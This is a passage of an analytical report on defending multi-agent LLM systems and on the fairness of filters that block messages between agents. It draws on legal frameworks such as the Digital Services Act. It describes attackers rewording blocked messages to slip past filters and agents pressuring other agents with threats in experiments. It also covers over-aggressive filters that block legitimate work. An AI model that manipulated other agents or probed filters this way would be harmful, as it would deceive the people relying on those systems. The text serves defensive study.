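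Correcting sentences improved accuracy much more than excluding votes did. On average, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower without the corrections and 6 points lower without the exclusions. With Qwen-Plus, the strongest of the three models, the exclusions added between 0.75 and 5.25 points. An operator who expected few attacks could therefore keep the corrections and let every agent vote, including honest agents that STAR wrongly flagged.

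STAR's scoring method puts detailed messages at a disadvantage because it adds up the model's doubts without dividing by the number of sentences. Suppose the model wrongly judges 3% of true sentences false. A message with two true sentences has about a 6% chance of having at least one sentence misjudged, and a message with 20 has about a 46% chance. An agent that sets out its evidence in full could therefore look more suspicious than one that states only a conclusion.

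The checker can also be wrong about facts it cannot look up, and Luo and colleagues leave the use of outside knowledge to future work. At the bank, it might judge the sentence about the renumbered street false and insert a correction stating that the baker gave two different addresses. That could be worse than blocking the message, because the correction would look to the decision agent like a checked fact against the baker. But STAR's corrections explain the supposed error, so the decision agent could at least notice the dispute. It could judge better if it also received the credit agent's original sentence.

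Checking sentences one by one may suit factual claims better than reasoning, because an argument can consist entirely of true sentences and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. In Luo and colleagues' tests across models and attacks, G-Safeguard beat STAR in three of the six comparisons on logic questions, while STAR won all twelve on the other two sets of questions. G-Safeguard's largest lead was 52% to 41%, for groups running on GPT-5-Nano whose attackers worked together.

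### Giving a risky agent a different job

The operator can also act before an agent sends anything. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, describe HalluProp, which estimates how likely each agent is to produce false or unsupported content. It compares the agent's role with the question and adds the risk that errors will reach the agent from others:

risk of agent i = 1 − (1 − own risk) × product over its senders of (1 − chance of passing on an error × sender's risk)

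For example, an agent might have a 10% risk on its own and receive messages from one agent with a 50% risk. If that sender has a 40% chance of passing on an error, the first agent's total risk is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5), or 28%. Silencing the first agent would remove an agent that is fairly reliable on its own. Closing the channel from the sender would bring the first agent's risk back to 10% and leave its other messages alone.

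HalluProp identified agents that would fail with an average AUROC of 0.846, so it would rank a reliable agent as riskier than a failing one in about 15% of such pairs. Because the score depends on agents' roles and connections rather than on what they write, an honest agent can't improve its score by sending a well-supported message.

When scores are this uncertain, the operator might make a risky agent a verifier instead of silencing it. A verifier checks the other agents' claims but doesn't contribute its own findings. The credit agent could still object to the fraud agent's report, but it might no longer be able to report the baker's repayment record.

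Even a weak verifier can find errors, but it will also challenge correct claims. Suppose 20 of every 100 claims are wrong, and the verifier challenges 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It would make eight useful challenges and eight mistaken ones. That may be worthwhile if the other agents check each challenge before they act on it. But an attacker working as a verifier could dispute any true claim to discredit it. Reassigning agents as verifiers therefore makes more sense when they are probably unreliable than when they are probably malicious.

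### One correction for the whole group

Repair can also make agents too similar. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* argues that a defence has this effect when it spreads one shared corrective item through the whole group, and proposes repairing infected agents locally instead.

A group can be less accurate when all its agents adopt the same correction. Suppose five agents vote and any correction has a 10% chance of being wrong. If all five adopt the same correction, the group is wrong 10% of the time. If each receives a separate correction and the errors are independent, a majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. Separate corrections lose much of this advantage if the same language model writes them all, since it may repeat its mistake.

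INFA-Guard can cause a similar loss even though it works on individual agents. It replaces every agent it classifies as an attacker with a copy of the same honest agent, the one with the lowest attack score. If it replaced three attackers in a group of eight, four agents would be identical. If the copied agent were wrong about something, its mistake would start with half the votes.

### The options compared

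None of these studies measured how often its intervention stopped or changed correct objections. The rows below also come from different tasks and attacks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

| Intervention | Stated benefit | Measured loss or cost | What these figures leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on MESA's top 20% of channels (Li and colleagues) | Prevented 32.2% of attacks | Utility of 93.3% in attack-free runs; 14.1% of legitimate messages wrongly flagged | Whether the detector blocks objections more often than other messages |
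| Detector on all channels (Li and colleagues) | Prevented 34.0% of attacks | Utility of 90.9% in attack-free runs; 14.0% of legitimate messages wrongly flagged | Whether the detector blocks objections more often than other messages |
| Fixed fields and less precise data (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | With GPT-5, cut privacy attacks from 84.7% to 10.2% and manipulation from 60.4% to 3.4% | With GPT-5, coverage of required items fell from 96.6% to 91.5% under privacy attacks | Performance without attacks; legitimate content with no field |
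| Replacing attackers and correcting misled agents (Zhou and colleagues) | With GPT-4o-mini, cut tool attacks from 67.5% to 2.1% | None in these figures | Honest agents wrongly replaced; the roles and memories lost with them |
| Correcting sentences and excluding votes (Luo and colleagues) | Raised correct answers under attack from 33% to 70% on average | About twice as many tokens | True sentences wrongly corrected; honest agents excluded from the vote |
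| Scoring agents before they send messages (Lin and colleagues) | Average AUROC of 0.846 at identifying agents that would fail | None in this figure | What the group loses if the operator silences or reassigns a reliable agent |

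## What is owed to those whose messages are blocked?

What an operator owes when it stops or changes an honest message, and to whom, depends on whose message it was.

### Is anyone being silenced?

On one view, messages inside an operator's system are only steps in a computation, so blocking one discards some intermediate text and denies nobody a chance to speak. Designers can build on this assumption without arguing for it. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) describes a personal assistant that hands parts of a job to "child" agents. The paper treats every agent as an untrusted process, lets the child agents communicate only through the software that supervises them, and justifies this restriction purely on security grounds.

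On another view, an agent carries the interests and words of the person it acts for, so blocking the agent can silence the person. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, comes close to this view. It predicts that agents will become the main way people use digital technology and points out that freedom of speech is worth little without forums where people can speak and be heard. The essay is about democracy, not blocked messages, but together these claims imply that a filter between agents could cut people off from one another.

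*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes that agents should operate as legally identifiable businesses. An agent might then have its own grounds for complaint when its messages are blocked, regardless of whom it acted for.

The computation view fits the bank's internal messages fairly well. When the bank's filter blocks the credit agent's explanation about the street, the bank is hiding information from itself and owes the credit agent nothing. But the blocked message also contained facts about the baker, and perhaps her own words. The bank owes her a fair decision based on the evidence she supplied, and would owe it just as much if it had lost her papers in some other way. It would be a stretch to say that the bank silenced her, because she wasn't taking part in the conversation.

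The same view is much less convincing when agents have different principals, as they do in the "agentic societies" described in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026). If a filter blocks an offer from the baker's agent to a supplier's agent, the baker loses a chance to make a deal, much as if the post office had lost her letter.

Nobody has to listen to a sender. A supplier can tell its own agent to ignore offers, just as a person can leave a letter unopened. A sender's complaint is strongest when a third party blocks messages between two people who are willing to deal with each other.

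### A test from human-rights law

In a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, applied human-rights law to automated moderation of what people post online. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to seek, receive and impart information. A state may restrict this right only if the restriction meets three conditions:

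- **Legality:** a law provides for the restriction, and its wording is not vague or overly broad.
- **Necessity:** the restriction is needed to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- **Proportionality:** the restriction goes no further than that purpose requires.

The treaty binds states, but companies also have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN's guiding principles on business. Wisniak accepts that a private platform may set stricter rules than international law does if they are necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Automated moderation is often not transparent enough to show that it meets these conditions.

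This analysis does not deal with agents, so applying it to them is an analogy. Suppose the baker bought a used oven from a retired baker through an online marketplace where both use agents. She then learns that this model of oven is dangerous, and her agent writes to the seller's agent: "The manufacturer has recalled this oven because it leaks gas. Refund my client by Friday or she will report the sale to the consumer authority." The marketplace's filter blocks the message as a threat.

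The marketplace has some reason to use such a filter. Chugh and colleagues had agents schedule meetings between professors and students, and told one student's agent to pressure the professor's agent, for instance by threatening to report the professor for discrimination. The pressure worked in three of ten runs when GPT-5.4 ran all the agents, and in one of ten when Claude Opus 4.8 ran one of them. The researchers suggest that an agent could have a "personal firewall" that blocks threatening or angry messages if its model tends to give in to them. But a student with a genuine complaint of discrimination might send much the same message.

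Legality would require the marketplace to publish a rule that its users could follow. A ban on "threats" is too vague if it covers both a threat of violence and a lawful warning about reporting someone to the authorities.

Protecting sellers from coercion is a legitimate aim, but blocking the message is probably unnecessary because a milder measure would achieve it. Wisniak mentions labels and added context as alternatives to removal. The marketplace could deliver the message with a label and require the seller's personal approval before the agent pays a refund. Fokou's design also saves a copy of a file before an agent overwrites or deletes it, so that the user can undo the change. That safeguard would help less here because it can't reverse a payment made through an outside service.

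Blocking the message fails the proportionality test because it spares the seller some pressure but hides the oven's gas leak, a loss far greater than the gain. Adding a label and an approval step would pass. A block would be easy to justify if the agent had threatened to burn down the seller's house.

Judging a whole filter also requires knowing its error rates, since a filter that misses most of what it is meant to stop is hard to call necessary. Wisniak cites a language-model moderation system that left 92.3% of acceptable content alone but caught only 43.1% of content that broke the rules.

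### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) turns some of these principles into duties for companies that carry other people's content. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If a hosting service removes or hides a user's content, or suspends the account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must normally give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule the service applied, any use of automation, how long the restriction lasts where relevant, and how the user can challenge it.

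Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, have further duties under Articles 20 and 21. They must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after the users learn of a decision, and they can't decide complaints by automation alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its decisions aren't binding. Small companies are mostly exempt from these additional duties.

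The Act gives these rights to people and organisations that use a service, so the marketplace would owe its reasons to the baker, not to her agent. The Act defines services by what they do with information, whether or not a person typed it, so it could cover some services that carry messages between agents. The table applies these definitions to four cases, and a court or regulator might read them differently.

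| Where the filter blocks the message | Likely position under the Act | Statement of reasons? | Complaint system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two of the bank's own agents | The bank isn't carrying anyone else's messages | No | No |
| Between the baker's agent and the bank | The bank is a party to the exchange, not an intermediary | No | No |
| On a private service that stores messages between two people's agents | Probably a hosting service | Probably | Probably not |
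| On a public board where agents post offers | Probably an online platform | Yes | Yes, unless the company is small |

The third row is based on recital 14, under which email and private messaging fall outside the definition of an online platform because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. A service that only transmits messages, without storing them as a host does, wouldn't owe a statement of reasons under Article 17 either. The marketplace in the oven example carries both public listings and private messages, so lawyers could argue about whether its complaint system has to cover the blocked message.

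On this reading, the Act would not help the baker when the bank's own filter blocks her agent, though laws on lending or data protection might.

Operators can also frustrate an appeal, as human users have found. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies that settle disputes under the Act, decides many cases in the user's favour by default because the platform hasn't supplied the disputed content. Courthouse News reports that platforms often blame "operational limitations" when users appeal against account suspensions. If an operator deleted the messages it blocked between agents, a reviewer would have nothing to examine. Default rulings put pressure on operators to keep records, but they would also favour any attacker who complained.

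A right to complain within six months is of little use if the agents decide within minutes and the outcome can't be changed. Restoring the credit agent's message after the bank has refused the loan wouldn't help the applicant unless the bank also reopened the application.

### Should the sender be told?

An operator that explains why it blocked a message often doesn't know whether it is helping an honest sender or an attacker. Suppose a baker's agent reports a recall and sets a deadline for a response, and a marketplace blocks the message as a demand with a threat attached. If the marketplace gave that reason, the agent could report the recall again without the deadline. A fraudster's agent could use the same explanation to reword a false demand politely and try to get it past the filter.

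People already adapt to filters without an explanation. Wisniak describes "algospeak", wording such as "unalive" for "suicide" that users adopt to get past automated moderation. Some use it to spread hateful content, and others to protect legitimate posts, such as evidence of human-rights abuses, from wrongful removal. Withholding explanations probably slows both groups down but doesn't stop them from adapting.

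Whether notice does more good than harm depends partly on how accurate the filter is. Let q be the share of blocked messages that were legitimate. Suppose notice allows an extra share g of honest senders to get a corrected message through, and an extra share k of attackers to get a harmful one through. If L is again the cost of losing a legitimate message and H the cost of delivering a harmful one, notice reduces the total loss when

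q × g × L > (1 − q) × k × H

In the bank's audit, three quarters of the flagged messages were legitimate. If H is nine times L, notice is worthwhile in that case only if it helps honest senders more than three times as much as it helps attackers (g > 3k). In the earlier example, one message in a thousand was malicious and 97% of the blocked messages were legitimate. With the same ratio of H to L, notice would be worthwhile there even if it helped attackers three times as much as honest senders. An operator therefore has the weakest case for staying silent when most of the messages its filter blocks are legitimate. The operator would have to measure g and k, for instance by testing how well honest and malicious agents rewrite blocked messages with and without an explanation.

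Blocking a message also affects its receiver. If the bank's decision agent receives nothing from the credit agent, it may assume that the credit agent agrees with the others or has nothing to add. The bank could prevent this by telling the decision agent that the filter is holding a message from the credit agent. The decision agent could then look for other evidence or wait for a review. An attacker would learn nothing from the notice unless the decision agent passed it on.

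An attacker might still exploit the waiting by sending messages designed to be held. Chugh and colleagues found that an agent could often delay a group meeting just by making excuses, because nobody had specified how many participants were enough or who could postpone it. The bank would likewise need to specify how long to wait and what to do when the time runs out.

Notices can also create needless traffic if agents reply to them. In the same experiments, GPT-5.4 agents that kept a separate context for each conversation sent an average of 162 messages to arrange one meeting between a student and a professor, largely because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other. A status code that needs no reply would be safer than a notice written in prose.

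### How much to reveal, and when

An operator can give the sender a general category for the block, such as "apparent instruction to disregard a warning", without revealing the filter's score or the words that triggered it. That would be enough for the credit agent to rephrase its message and cite the city's record. The category would also help an attacker, but less than the exact trigger would.

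Even a bare notice that a message was blocked can help an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose each new wording has an independent 10% chance of getting through. An attacker who immediately learns the result of each attempt has about an 88% chance of success within 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the operator allows only three attempts, the chance falls to 27%. Delaying each notice has a similar effect because the attacker has time for fewer attempts.

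Delaying the notice also hurts honest senders, who may have only minutes before the group decides. The bank could hold back the notice while the agents are still collecting information, but it should send it before the decision becomes final. If it can't do that safely, a person could review the message before then.

Some blocks need more explanation than others. Wisniak cites Tao Huang's argument that straightforward moderation decisions should be accurate, fast and transparent, while complex ones also need reasoned justification and a chance for users to participate. A short code might be enough for a message in the wrong format, but when a blocked objection could change whether someone gets a loan, a reviewer should read the case file and give a reason.

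### Independent review and limits on isolation

A reviewer who doesn't work for the operator could examine a random sample of blocks and hear individual complaints. Wisniak explains that Article 2(3) of the same human-rights treaty entitles people to an effective remedy when someone violates their rights. For the baker, that would mean a fresh decision with the missing evidence included. The reviewer would also need the power to order that decision, because access to the logs alone would only let them describe the mistake.

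Isolating an agent needs stricter limits than blocking a single message because isolation also stops messages that nobody has judged. SentinelNet isolates agents permanently, but the operator could instead make every isolation expire unless the operator finds new evidence against the agent. The limit should be counted in rounds or decisions, since even a one-hour limit could outlast the whole case.

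An expiry date on blocks would also let attackers return. A returning agent could go through a trial period in which a person or a second filter checks its messages before delivery. This still restricts the agent, but an honest one could use it to show that it is reliable.

### Proposals for shared institutions

When agents have different principals, the operator who blocked a message is a poor sole judge of whether the block was fair. Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", a software layer that manages an agent's dealings with other people's agents. Each agent would have a verifiable identity and keep a signed record of who sent what and when. Shared institutions could inspect these records after a dispute and impose penalties.

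Signed records would make it harder for an intermediary to deny receiving a message. The baker's agent could produce its copy, and a reviewer could compare it with the seller's record to find out whether the message had arrived. The records wouldn't show whether the filter had a good reason to block it.

The proposal also requires the system to ensure that, when agents take turns in a group, malicious agents can't keep an honest one from ever getting a turn. This is a modest protection for speakers, since it guarantees only the chance to send a message, which each recipient's personal firewall could still reject.

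The harshest penalty in the proposal is to revoke an agent's access, which other agents' firewalls would then enforce. This would effectively cut the agent off from the whole network, so a mistake could leave the baker's agent unable to reach any bank, supplier or customer. Chugh and colleagues leave open who would write the rules and decide the penalties. They haven't tested whether the full design works, so it is best read as a list of tools an institution would need.

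Ruan focuses on dividing power between institutions. One branch would set the rules for a task, another would carry it out, and a third would check the results and settle disputes. Difficult cases would go to a "Judicial DAO", a decentralised organisation that runs on a blockchain, and permanent logs would supply the evidence. An operator then couldn't write a rule, apply it to the baker's agent and also rule on her complaint.

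The design could also spread mistakes. After detecting a violation, the system would update its rules everywhere and could seize the offender's deposit or suspend its payments. Ruan presents this as a way to make the whole network safer after each incident. But if the judges mistook an honest warning for an attack, the new rule could block similar warnings throughout the network.

Ruan's paper hasn't been through peer review, and its case study of international payments illustrates the design without testing it. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which has a commercial interest in the proposal because the proposed economy would run on NetX's token. Ruan also acknowledges that more work is needed to establish when all participants would have reason to accept the organisation's decisions.

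### Operators who benefit from a block

An operator may have a financial reason to leave a faulty filter alone. Suppose a marketplace offers its own buying agent and trains its filter on that agent's messages. The filter might then wrongly block 1% of that agent's offers, which resemble the training data, and 8% of a rival agent's. This gap can arise without anyone planning it, but once managers know about it, they can keep it and describe it as an unavoidable side effect of security.

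The marketplace could be right that some rival agents are dangerous, so a high block rate doesn't prove bad faith. An outside tester could check for bias by sending matched pairs of honest offers, one in the style of the marketplace's own agent and one in the style of a rival's. The marketplace should also have to apply the same blocking threshold to its own agent. If it refuses both, its safety argument is hard to believe.

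Competition may not protect users. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that agents owned by large platforms could monitor and govern almost everything their users do online. A market where people can easily switch agents would reduce this danger, but according to the essay, such a market is unlikely to last without deliberate support.

Switching to another service also helps less if both services use the same filter. Wisniak notes that platforms adopting a ready-made guard model can inherit its decisions even when their own policies differ. A second bank that used the same guard model might block the baker's message too.

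Users also have little say over the rules. PACE (2025), a report from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, says that social media companies set their moderation rules in contracts that users can only accept or reject. It recommends that states correct this imbalance without pushing companies to remove too much content. A law that punished operators of filters between agents for every attack they let through, but never for a false block, would push them to block too much.

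### Users who switch the filter off

A filter that makes too many mistakes may also lose the trust of the people it protects. Fokou argues that false blocks disrupt people's work and lead them to disable the safety layer, as happened with overly aggressive antivirus software. The comparison is plausible, but Fokou didn't measure how often users of agents disable safety layers.

Fokou's tests show how much work a strict setting can disrupt, though they covered actions such as writing files and sending email, not messages between agents. At the strictest setting, the system blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of 50 legitimate actions. At the default setting, it blocked 277 attacks and no legitimate actions. Most of the strict setting's errors came from a classifier trained on prompt injections, which labeled ordinary actions as attacks with high confidence.

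The strict setting stopped only 1.1% more of the attacks. If more than about 1.1% of its users switched it off in frustration, and everyone kept the default on, the strict setting would stop fewer attacks overall. The default probably isn't quite as good as these figures suggest, because Fokou changed the default's rules after early tests exposed gaps. The test included only 50 legitimate actions, so the default's false positive rate could be as high as about 6%.

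One way to reduce frustration is to let the system learn which actions a user always approves and stop asking about them. Fokou considers this promising but points out that an attacker could exploit it by requesting a series of harmless actions until the system learned to be permissive.
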